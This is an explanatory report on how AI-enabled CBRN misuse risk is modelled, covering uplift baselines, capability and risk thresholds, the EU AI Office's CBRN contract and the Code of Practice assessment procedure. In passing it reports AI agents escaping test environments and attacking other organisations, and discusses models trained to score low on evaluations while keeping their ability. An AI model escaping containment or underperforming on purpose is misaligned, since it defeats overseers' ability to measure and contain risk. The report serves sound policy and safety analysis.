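# Threat modelling for AI-enabled CBRN misuse: how risk models, scenarios and thresholds are built with a regulator

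## What threat models, scenarios and thresholds are

Arms-control officials and counter-terrorism agencies have worked on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons for decades. Since about 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have also had to consider whether a model could help someone make or use one of these weapons when they would otherwise have failed. Threat modelling tries to answer that question in enough detail to act on. It covers who might try, which parts of the attempt an AI model would make easier, how likely and how bad the result would be, and how capable a model may become before its developer has to add safeguards or stop. AI companies and independent research groups do this work. In the European Union, the regulator also takes part through the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models under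 the AI Act.

### From a threat model to a risk model

A threat model describes who might cause harm, with what aim and means, and through which steps. For CBRN, the actor could be one person, a group or a state. The means include money, training, equipment and access to materials. The steps are planning, obtaining materials, producing the weapon and delivering it.

Authors differ slightly in how they use the term "threat modelling". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats it as risk modelling that involves an adversary who intends harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) makes the same distinction, since some AI risks involve no attacker. CBRN misuse does involve one, so the term applies to it.

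A threat model alone is too broad to test. "Terrorists use a chatbot to build a weapon" covers thousands of different stories, and an AI model may matter a great deal in some and hardly at all in others. A risk scenario is one of these stories, a concrete path from a model's capability to a harm, described specifically enough to test or estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) builds scenarios by listing possible actors, targets and means of attack, then keeping the most relevant combinations. For example, one scenario might be that a single person without specialist training, aiming to cause mass casualties, relies on an AI model for planning and production. An evaluator can then recruit volunteers with that level of training and see how much they can do. An expert can estimate how often such a person would fail at production, but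 could not sensibly do so for "terrorists" in general.

The scenario becomes a risk model once analysts attach numbers to its parts. Murray and colleagues multiply three numbers: how often someone attempts the scenario, the chance that they complete it, and the harm if they do. Where records are thin, analysts get the numbers through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates from specialists. They may also tie the numbers to a key risk indicator, which is a measurable proxy, such as a test score, for some part of the risk model. The finished model should support claims such as "a score above this level on this test implies, with 90% confidence, more than $1 billion in expected damage a year".

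A test score alone does not support such a claim. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model. They say the scores cannot guide a decision directly, because decision-makers need to know likelihood and harm, which the scores do not measure. They are equally critical of unquantified scenarios, which give no basis for weighing a risk against a cost.

### The nuclear precedent

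The method of estimating a disaster's probability from the probabilities of its component events comes from aerospace and nuclear engineering. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace its first large-scale use to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). At the time, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. That record could only rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate above roughly one melt in 70 reactor-years, and it was compatible with any lower rate.

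The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initial failure and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted outcome, such as a failed cooling system, to the broken pumps, stuck valves and operator mistakes that could cause it. Nobody had data on core melts, so the team estimated their frequency using data on components such as pumps and valves. It estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a one in 200 chance each year across the 100 reactors it expected by 1980. Using weather records and census figures as well, it estimated the chance of an accident with ten or more deaths at one in 3 million per plant per year, which implies that about one melt in 150 would kill that many people.

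In the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the agency's historian, Tom Wellock, recounts that an outside review praised the study's method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and complained of the summary's "soothing tones". The Commission disavowed the summary, although notes under its charts did give the uncertainty in the probabilities, a factor of five either way. Two months after the disavowal, a small loss of coolant and operator error destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. The study had identified both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Its account of the paths to a meltdown therefore earned more trust than its headline probabilities did, and CBRN modellers should probably expect something similar.

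Biosecurity analysts draw comparable chains for deliberate attacks. Chin's runs from a hazard (an AI model with CBRN capabilities), through an event (a release), to a consequence (mass injury and loss of life), and shows where a safeguard could interrupt it. Chin attaches no probabilities to the chain, and anyone who does needs to be careful about multiplying them, because the steps may not be independent. Four steps with an even chance each have a one in sixteen chance overall if they are independent, but a one in two chance if one underlying competence decides all four, so that whoever gets through the first gets through the rest. Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook this dependence. The problem is worse with an adversary than with a reactor, because an adversary who is blocked can look for another way through.

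### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. The baseline is what the same person can do without it, using a stated set of other tools. For example, suppose 100 people who have never baked try to make a sourdough loaf with a cookbook and a search engine, and 30 succeed. Another 100 beginners have the same tools plus an AI model, and 45 succeed. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If the first group had no cookbook or search engine, perhaps 5 would succeed, and the same model would appear to give an uplift of 40 points. If both groups were professional bakers, the uplift would be zero. An uplift figure therefore means little unless the reader knows who the users were and what tools the comparison group had.

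Uplift also differs from the added risk to the world. If none of the beginners wants to bake, 15 points of uplift produce no extra bread. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes the two by defining baseline risk as the risk when attackers make no significant use of AI, and marginal risk as the amount added when every attacker in the scenario uses AI fully.

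The choice of baseline affects policy. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) ask whether the baseline should include existing AI systems, and if so, whether those should include the company's own or only its competitors'. A company that compares each new model with its last one can report a small increase every time while the total increase over a search-engine baseline keeps growing. If companies count the systems they expect from rivals, each can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own. Koessler and colleagues also want the increase stated in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

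Jackson and colleagues expect baseline data on attacks carried out without AI to become increasingly hard to obtain as people start to use AI in everything they do. Trials with recruited participants may then be the only way to measure the difference AI makes.

### Two kinds of threshold

A risk model affects a decision when someone sets a threshold. A risk threshold is a level of expected or probable harm above which a risk is unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues give examples from older industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

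A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards or halt, such as "the model can give a novice substantial help in producing a weapon". Unlike a risk threshold, it doesn't specify a probability or quantity of harm, but people confuse the two terms. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds". The EU Code of Practice, a set of commitments for companies under the AI Act, uses "systemic risk tier" for a defined level of risk stated at least partly in terms of model capabilities.

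Companies first collectively promised to set thresholds at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu.ai, voluntarily agreed to publish frameworks setting out when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless mitigated. In the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 countries and the EU agreed the next day to develop shared risk thresholds. They named the ability to meaningfully help non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons as one capability that could pose severe risks. The companies' agreement let them define thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors, and they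 have mostly used capability.

Koessler and colleagues, writing a month after the Seoul summit, accept that capability thresholds are the practical tool for now, because testing an AI model is much easier than estimating what harm will follow from its release. They argue that a company or regulator should first decide what level of risk it will not accept, then build risk models of the main scenarios. It should use those risk models to find the capability at which risk exceeds the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back under. That capability becomes the threshold, and day-to-day decisions are then based on tests of whether a model has reached it.

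They give several reasons for basing thresholds on a common measure of harm. Without one, a cyber threshold and a biological threshold may allow quite different levels of risk, leading a company to misdirect its safety effort. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company with a finished product to decide that whatever risk it carries is acceptable. And a threshold based only on the possibility of harm can be too strict, because it ignores everything else that has to go wrong before harm occurs. They thought companies were mostly setting thresholds this way in 2024.

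Koessler and colleagues also see serious difficulties with risk thresholds. There is little incident data, so estimates rely on modelling and expert judgement. A company that knows the limit has a motive to produce a low estimate. Somebody must also choose the limit, which means putting a value on lives and deciding how cautious to be under uncertainty. Other industries have no agreed figure to copy. In one survey the paper cites, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The time window also matters, since twelve months would suit a company's planning cycle but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, and they regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define the limits.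 The reactor team also left the question of acceptable risk to a broader segment of society.

Under this scheme, risk estimates that are too unreliable to decide whether a model is released still help set the capability threshold. The proposal is still mostly sound, because the estimates are made in advance, when outsiders can challenge them, and the threshold can be changed when better evidence arrives. But a threshold derived this way is only as reliable as the risk model it is based on.

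Practice has not gone far in this direction. Two years after Seoul, Jackson and colleagues still find that thresholds are largely qualitative or based on capability, and that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise criticises a company for promising to measure "material uplift" in controlled trials without saying how much uplift is material. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) applies Koessler and colleagues' approach to cyberattacks, combining capability with other elements of the risk to make thresholds specific enough to quantify, but for CBRN there is less information to base those numbers on.

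### Why CBRN is hard to model

CBRN covers four different problems. A nuclear explosive depends on material that states produce and guard. Practical skill matters more in the biological domain, and contagion can spread the harm far beyond where it began. Chemical and radiological harm usually stays nearer the point of release, and a radiological incident may do more damage through contamination and disruption than through deaths. The list of steps can look similar in all four domains, but which step is hard, and therefore where an AI model could make a difference, varies. A modeller can therefore infer little about one domain from an uplift figure measured in another.

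Sophisticated attacks are also very rare. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk. The bound is loose, as it was for the reactor record, because thirty years without a given kind of event rule out only rates above about one in ten per year. The record also comes from a time before capable AI models. The few attacks on record may not resemble the scenario of interest either. Chin's precedent is the 2001 letter attacks in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the perpetrator had expert knowledge and access to highly sophisticated laboratory equipment, whereas company thresholds mostly concern non-experts, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

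Secrecy also makes risk models harder to build and review. Koessler and colleagues write that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on how many malicious actors exist, what they can do and what they want. A risk model needs both kinds of information, but combining them in public can create an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. A good CBRN risk model identifies the steps at which attackers usually fail and estimates how much help would get them through. These details are the most useful part of the model, but its makers also have the most reason to withhold them. Outside reviewers may then see a final estimate without the evidence for the step that most affects it.

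## The European Commission's contract for CBRN risk models

A regulator needs risk models before it can set limits on CBRN risk, and the European Commission chose to buy them. In 2025 it invited bids for a contract to help the AI Office enforce the AI Act. In February 2026 a group of six organisations announced that it had won the CBRN part.

### The tender and its six lots

MLex reported the tender on 2 May 2025 in *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission*. Bidding opened in July and closed on 25 August, according to Werner's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), and the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the exact budget as €9,080,000.

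The Commission split the work into six lots and let organisations bid for each one separately. Five of the lots each cover a "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the planned value of each lot. SamuelK works for a procurement consultancy and was urging AI safety organisations to bid.

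| Lot | Subject | Planned value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

These figures date from before the award, so the agreed price of Lot 1 may differ.

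The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (reference EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032), sets out the same tasks for all five risk lots. The contractor and the AI Office jointly hold several risk modelling workshops to produce a risk model, risk scenarios and "corresponding thresholds". The contractor then develops new tests that stay private to the Commission and fits existing public tests into the same framework. It also writes a standard procedure and a reporting template so that different people assess the same AI model in the same way.

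The AI Office can also order complex evaluations as needed, including uplift studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous help out of a model or break its safeguards. The contractor regularly briefs the AI Office on new models, incidents, safeguards and techniques for getting more capability out of a model. The amount of each task varies by lot.

The order of the tasks follows the scheme Koessler and colleagues proposed. Workshop participants first decide which scenarios matter, and the results then inform the choice of tests.

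The notice does not specify whether "corresponding thresholds" means capability thresholds or risk thresholds. Specialists can reasonably propose a capability threshold, but a contractor has no mandate to decide what level of risk is acceptable. If the workshops produce capability thresholds and nobody records the level of risk they are based on, the contractor will in effect have made that decision.

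### Who won the CBRN lot

The lead contractor is FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation founded in 2022. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), divides the work by expertise:

- FAR.AI covers AI safety research and red-teaming.
- SecureBio assesses biological threats.
- SaferAI works on AI governance and risk modelling.
- GovAI, a subcontractor, works on threat modelling.
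- Nemesys Insights, also a subcontractor, brings knowledge of all four kinds of CBRN threat.
- Equistamp, the remaining subcontractor, does the engineering that evaluations need.

Some of these organisations had already published on how to do this work. Murray and colleagues developed their quantitative risk modelling method at SaferAI, and Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper on risk thresholds at GovAI. At least part of the consortium will therefore probably push for quantitative models. In the notice's short description, the Commission asks for "a risk model" without specifying whether it must include estimates of frequency or harm.

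FAR.AI promises the AI Office threat models, benchmarks for the scenarios identified in them, and assessments of the most advanced AI models. *SecureBio Selected to Develop Bio-Evals for the European Commission* (SecureBio, 2026) describes the biological work in more detail. SecureBio will fit its existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework. It will write new tests for biological scenarios that current ones miss, and build the software to run them consistently. It will also check the quality of the tests and give them to human experts to establish what a score means. For example, if a model answers 60% of the questions correctly, the AI Office should react differently depending on whether specialists average 40% or 90%.

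The programme runs for three years. Technopolis Group, which leads the sociotechnical lot, first met with the Commission in January 2026 and expects to finish at the end of 2028. If Lot 1 keeps a similar schedule, the AI Office will be applying thresholds from early workshops to models that appear two years later. A threshold can still apply by then if it describes an ability, such as helping a beginner complete production. The estimates behind it will go out of date sooner, because attackers' other tools will improve and change the baseline. The regular briefings are useful only if they lead someone to revise the risk model.

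In a made-up example, the workshops examine a scenario in which one person without specialist training relies on an AI model for planning and production. The experts estimate that one in 100 such attempts would succeed today, and that a model scoring above 70% on one of the private tests would raise this to three in 100. With one attempt a year, that means one extra attack every 50 years on average. If the Commission considers this unacceptable, 70% becomes the threshold. The reporting template would then record which version of a model the evaluators tested, whether its safeguards were on, and how many tries they gave it.

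### What the AI Office can do with the result

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor whether providers comply, and Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability. In extreme cases, the Commission can have a model withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

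Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, more than 300 times the planned value of Lot 1. A company facing a fine that large, or the loss of the European market, has a strong reason to contest the evidence.

A risk model would help the AI Office at each stage. In the example above, the office could use Article 91 to ask a provider what its own tests found about help with production, and which safeguards cover it. If the answers were inadequate, it could run the private test under Article 92. If the AI model scored 78%, the office could cite the scenario, the estimates and the threshold when requesting stronger safeguards under Article 93. Without a risk model, it would have only a high score on a difficult test, and the provider could reply that no harm follows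 from the score.

It is less clear how early the AI Office can step in. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who took a narrower view, saying the Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless the model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. According to the same article, some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. Timing matters a great deal for CBRN because withdrawing a model doesn't take back the information it has already given someone. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office may have to rely on companies' own assessments before release, when a test would prevent the most harm.

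### The first requests for information

The AI Office began using its powers within a month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August. By then, a Commission spokesman had confirmed that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

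Most of the requests had little to do with weapons. Mondaq describes one set, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data. Another set concerned security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not publish the names of the companies that received this second set. In October, however, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, named OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview and said that several Chinese companies had also received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

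Cyber incidents prompted the safety questions. Over the summer, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Virkkunen said in the same interview that the risks were "mainly" in cybersecurity for now, and described biological weapons and terrorists as a more serious future danger. In early November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies report incidents, but the Commission still lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press.

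Supervising by responding to incidents works tolerably for cyberattacks, which are frequent enough for a regulator to learn from. It would work poorly for CBRN risks, because the first clear incident could be a mass-casualty attack. The AI Office would need to act before any incident, using a test result and a risk model. Lot 1 should supply both, but none of the publicly described requests appears to draw on it so far.

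### The case for and against outside contractors

Hiring outsiders eases a staffing problem for the Commission. Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped draft the AI Act, told a 2025 conference that regulators need "real experts" to oversee AI companies. He also warned, the Future of Life Institute reports, that EU member states were losing technical staff to better-paid jobs in the technology industry. The Commission competes with the same employers. For CBRN, it would need both AI model testers and specialists in each kind of weapon, and it may not have enough work to employ them all permanently.

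The contract also gives the Commission a team with relevant experience. SecureBio had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lot 1 is an exception to SamuelK's complaint that EU contracts on AI usually go to standard consultancies that know the paperwork but little about the risks.

The Commission may, however, end up with a risk model that its staff do not understand well enough to change. Such a model depends on many small judgements, such as leaving out one type of actor or rating a certain step as hard, and a final report records only some of these judgements and the reasons for them. When a new AI model appears, officials who can't redo the estimates will have to ask the contractor how it affects the risk. The consortium will also help design the scenarios, write the tests, carry out some of the evaluations and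 report on new developments. If it overlooks a type of attacker at the start, the tests and briefings will probably omit that attacker too.

The Commission has some protection against this. Its staff take part in the workshops, and a scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and could review the results. According to etailment, the Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself. Using contractors is a sensible way to get a first risk model quickly, but the AI Office should be able to update it without them by the end of the three years.

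### Private tests and public methods

There are two good reasons to keep the tests private. The first is that a developer that knows the questions can train its model to do well or badly on them. For CBRN, a developer would usually want a low score, so it might teach the model to refuse those questions while leaving the underlying ability intact. A model can also be trained on the questions by accident if they are online and end up in the training data. The second reason is that detailed tests can be an information hazard.

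But outside scientists, who often find faults in public tests, could not check secret ones. Some questions may have wrong answers, or measure textbook knowledge when the scenario depends on practical skill. A provider facing a restriction would also want to see the evidence against it, and a court might agree that it should.

The Commission has been more open about other technical work under the Act. Between September 2024 and June 2025 its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, coordinated a pool of experts on how to decide which models count as general-purpose and which might pose systemic risks. In October 2025 the JRC (2025) announced the publication of a collection of the experts' reports. Those questions are much less sensitive than CBRN scenarios, so the Commission could not copy this approach for Lot 1 without changes.

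The public can see Lot 1's tender notice, its planned budget, the names and roles of the contractors, and a general list of tasks. As of late 2026, no risk model, scenario or threshold from its workshops appears to be public. The contractors' announcements do not give the dates of the workshops or say who will take part. Some of these gaps are to be expected in the first year of a three-year contract, and parts of the output should stay secret permanently.

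The Commission could still publish a good deal without helping an attacker. It could describe the types of actor in general terms and report the number of experts, how far they disagreed, the level of risk behind each threshold, and how human specialists scored on the tests. It could let cleared reviewers see the rest. The case for publication is strongest for the level of acceptable risk, because it is a political choice and reveals nothing about how to build a weapon.

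Not all of the tests will be private. The contract includes existing public evaluations, and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test was in use before the Commission hired the company's team. Established tests let the AI Office compare its results with other people's, but they are weaker evidence that a model is safe because developers have had time to prepare for them. Using both kinds seems right, because if a model does much worse on a familiar test than on a private one of similar difficulty, the AI Office would have reason to suspect that its developer had trained it to score low on the familiar one.

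### One lot for four kinds of weapon

The Commission put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in one lot of the contract and cyberattacks in another. Grouping the four weapons is practical because they share a basic sequence of steps, so one team can use the same method and reporting template for all of them. The team can also state the thresholds in a common measure of harm, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, and it is more likely than separate teams to notice when a safeguard against one weapon would push an attacker towards another.

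The budget is small for this work, however. The planned €1.8 million comes to €600,000 a year, and the team needs separate estimates for each of the four CBRN domains. An equal split would leave €150,000 a year for each. Workshops and written tests are feasible on that budget, but large uplift studies, which need recruits, supervisors and sometimes laboratories, would use it up quickly.

The consortium will probably concentrate on biology. SecureBio specialises in it and has published a detailed plan, whereas Nemesys Insights is the only member that FAR.AI lists for chemical, radiological and nuclear expertise. This emphasis may be justified, but it should be based on the risk model. If the team focuses on biology because that is what it knows best, having few chemical or radiological scenarios could give the false impression that those risks are small. To prevent this, the AI Office could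 ask for a brief comparison of all four domains before it orders detailed work on any of them.

### Contractors who also test for AI companies

The organisations that know how to test advanced models often learned by working with the companies that make them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report published with the model in 2025, describes outside testing by FAR.AI and SecureBio. This experience is valuable to the Commission because people who have tested an unreleased model know what access to ask for, how safeguards can distort a result and how much effort it takes to bring out a model's full ability. If the Commission had excluded everyone with such ties, it might have had few qualified bidders.

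The same ties create conflicts of interest. A contractor that hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to avoid thresholds that would keep the developer's next model off the market. Someone who tested a model for its developer may later have to judge for the Commission whether that testing was good enough. A specialist who writes private questions for the Commission may also unintentionally leak information about them when advising a company.

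The AI Act is likely to make this problem worse. According to ECO, Virkkunen told reporters in November that companies with very capable models must use outside experts to test them. This requirement raises demand for the same few specialists the Commission needs for its own evaluations.

The Commission has started to work on independence, but mainly for evaluators that companies hire. In June 2026, its *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for July, on the qualifications and independence these evaluators should have. The call explicitly left out the independent experts whom the Commission itself may appoint under Article 92, because the Act has separate requirements for them. It is unclear whether those requirements would cover the Lot 1 contractors. They probably should cover a contractor who evaluates a model on the Commission's behalf, but they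 might not cover one who only designs the test, even though that contractor has nearly as much influence over the outcome.

Commission service contracts normally require contractors to report conflicts of interest. Neither FAR.AI nor SecureBio explained in its announcement how this would work for Lot 1. A public list of each contractor's paid and unpaid work for AI companies would be an easy first step. The AI Office could also bar people who tested a model for its developer from assessing that model again for the Commission, and bar those who write its private tests from doing similar work for companies during the contract. The office would lose some expertise under these rules, but it could limit the loss by letting contractors with industry ties help build the scenarios, where other experts can challenge their work, while its own staff run the final tests and interpret the scores.

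## What the EU Code of Practice asks of a company's risk assessment

While contractors build a CBRN risk model for the AI Office, companies have to assess the risks of their most capable models themselves. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for doing so. The Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts to lead the drafting.

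Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act, but following it isn't conclusive proof. A company that hasn't signed may use another method, but the Commission still draws on the Code when judging that method, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. Just before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work lines up with the Code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

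The chapter applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The drafters assumed the chapter would affect about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass this limit within a few years and urged the Commission to keep the obligations focused on the most advanced ones.

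Before releasing such a model, a company identifies its systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Suppose a company is about to do this for the CBRN risk of a new model.

### Identifying the risk and writing scenarios

Every signatory must assess CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, but has some freedom to decide which other risks are systemic. The chapter defines the CBRN risk as the risk that a model helps to bring about an attack or an accident in any of the four domains. The definition covers a model that makes an attack significantly easier for people who intend harm, and one that significantly raises the harm they could do. A company must therefore consider whether its model could help a trained specialist do more damage, as well as whether it could help a beginner.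 It must also consider accidents. The chapter gives no figure for how large a change counts as significant.

Measure 2.2 is a single sentence requiring the company to develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, in an appropriate number and level of detail. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so one company could write three CBRN scenarios and another forty.

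The choice of scenarios affects later testing, because evaluators trying to bring out a model's full ability must at least match the skill of the attackers in the scenario. That minimum is low if the only attacker is a beginner typing questions into a chatbot, but if the scenarios include a well-funded group that could retrain the model to stop it refusing, evaluators have to try retraining it too. The chapter separately requires state-of-the-art techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, which should limit the harm done by a narrow set of scenarios. A company still has some incentive to choose scenarios with weak attackers.

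In the example, the company starts with a scenario in which one person without specialist training relies on the model for planning and production. It would also need a scenario with a skilled attacker and one with an accident, and it would need to address each of the four CBRN domains.

### Gathering evidence

Next, the company collects facts that don't depend on the particular model, which the chapter calls model-independent information. Sources include research literature, records of past incidents, expert panels and surveys of what competing models can do. For the untrained-person scenario, this information should show how often such people try and where they fail.

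The chapter doesn't specify a baseline for measuring uplift. GovAI complains that biological evaluations are hard to compare across companies because they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

The requirements for evaluations are much more detailed. Permitted methods range from question sets to uplift studies, and the company must also do open-ended testing to look for unexpected abilities. Results must be reproducible and give a fair indication of how the model behaves outside the test. Evaluators should have relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field, and access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. The chapter suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most risks and methods, though a proper uplift study could easily take longer.

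The company must also bring in outside evaluators who don't depend on it financially. If it searches early and finds nobody qualified, it can go ahead without them, but it has to allow for the extra uncertainty. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on the AI Office's workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence.

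A company can also skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must raise no materially different scenario, score no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from minor increases that don't matter for the risk) and have no other known feature that would materially increase the risk. This saves work on small updates. But the reference model may never have gone through the full procedure, because it can be one that was on the market before the chapter appeared, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

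A report from the JRC, the Commission's science service, proposes a tiered system that combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks, so that not every model has to go through the most expensive evaluations.

### From scenarios to an estimate

Measure 3.3 requires the company to build on its scenarios using "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond "best practice". It defines best practice as the methods that providers accept as the best, but does not name any method that counts as state of the art.

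Under this definition, a company can't defend a weak risk model just by showing that its competitors use the same one. But researchers disagree about which methods are at the forefront, so the company has a lot of room to choose. Murray and colleagues' method, which quantifies each part of a scenario, is an obvious candidate. The AI Office would struggle to insist on it, because the glossary describes risk modelling only as specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise, which is closer to threat modelling and doesn't require numbers.

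Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, which can be qualitative. Suppose one company estimates a 1–3% chance per year of an attack that kills between 100 and 1,000 people, and another describes the same risk as "probability: unlikely, impact: high". The first estimate implies 1 to 30 expected deaths a year. That range is wide, but the AI Office can challenge it and compare it with other estimates. The AI Office can't tell from the second description whether that company agrees with the first or thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller.

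A wide numerical range with its assumptions stated would be better than a word like "unlikely", which makes the same uncertainty harder to see. There is still a reasonable case for allowing estimates in words, because CBRN estimates rest on little data and a company forced to produce a number may produce a meaningless one.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The company must define systemic risk tiers for CBRN and the other three compulsory risks, but can use other criteria instead for some other risks. The tiers must be measurable and refer to model capabilities, and at least one must be a tier that the model hasn't reached. The company writes the tiers itself and must justify how they keep the risk acceptable. The chapter sets no limit on acceptable risk in deaths, money or probability.

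This is close to what Koessler and colleagues proposed, but it does not link an unacceptable level of risk to a capability. Under the Code, a company must estimate the risk and take the estimate into account, but it may define its tiers without using the estimate. However, in the glossary, a tier corresponds to "a certain level of systemic risk". The AI Office could therefore ask each company what that level is, which may be the most useful question it can ask.

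The company must also leave a safety margin. If it believes that beginners start to benefit when a model scores 70% on a test, it might act at 60%, in case evaluators missed part of the model's ability or users find ways around the safeguards. The chapter lists such uncertainties but doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

Suppose the model scores 64%. The company can't proceed until it has shown that the risk is acceptable with safeguards in place. It might restrict who can use the model, add filters, test whether determined users can get around them, and then repeat the risk identification, analysis and decision. If the model is already on sale, the company may have to withdraw or recall it.

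The AI Office receives a report with the company's reasons, the conditions under which they would no longer hold, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. The report also includes the evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public gets a summary at most, with sensitive details removed.

### METR's sample tier

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company's CBRN tier might look like. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote it from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer. METR stresses that the document is not a recommendation and that the safeguards in it may be insufficient.

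A model reaches the tier if it can give non-experts interactive, expert-level guidance that significantly increases their chance of developing, acquiring or deploying a chemical or biological weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. This wording outlines a scenario in which a non-expert attacker uses the model as a tutor and causes mass casualties. A full scenario would add the attacker's resources and the steps at which the guidance makes a difference.

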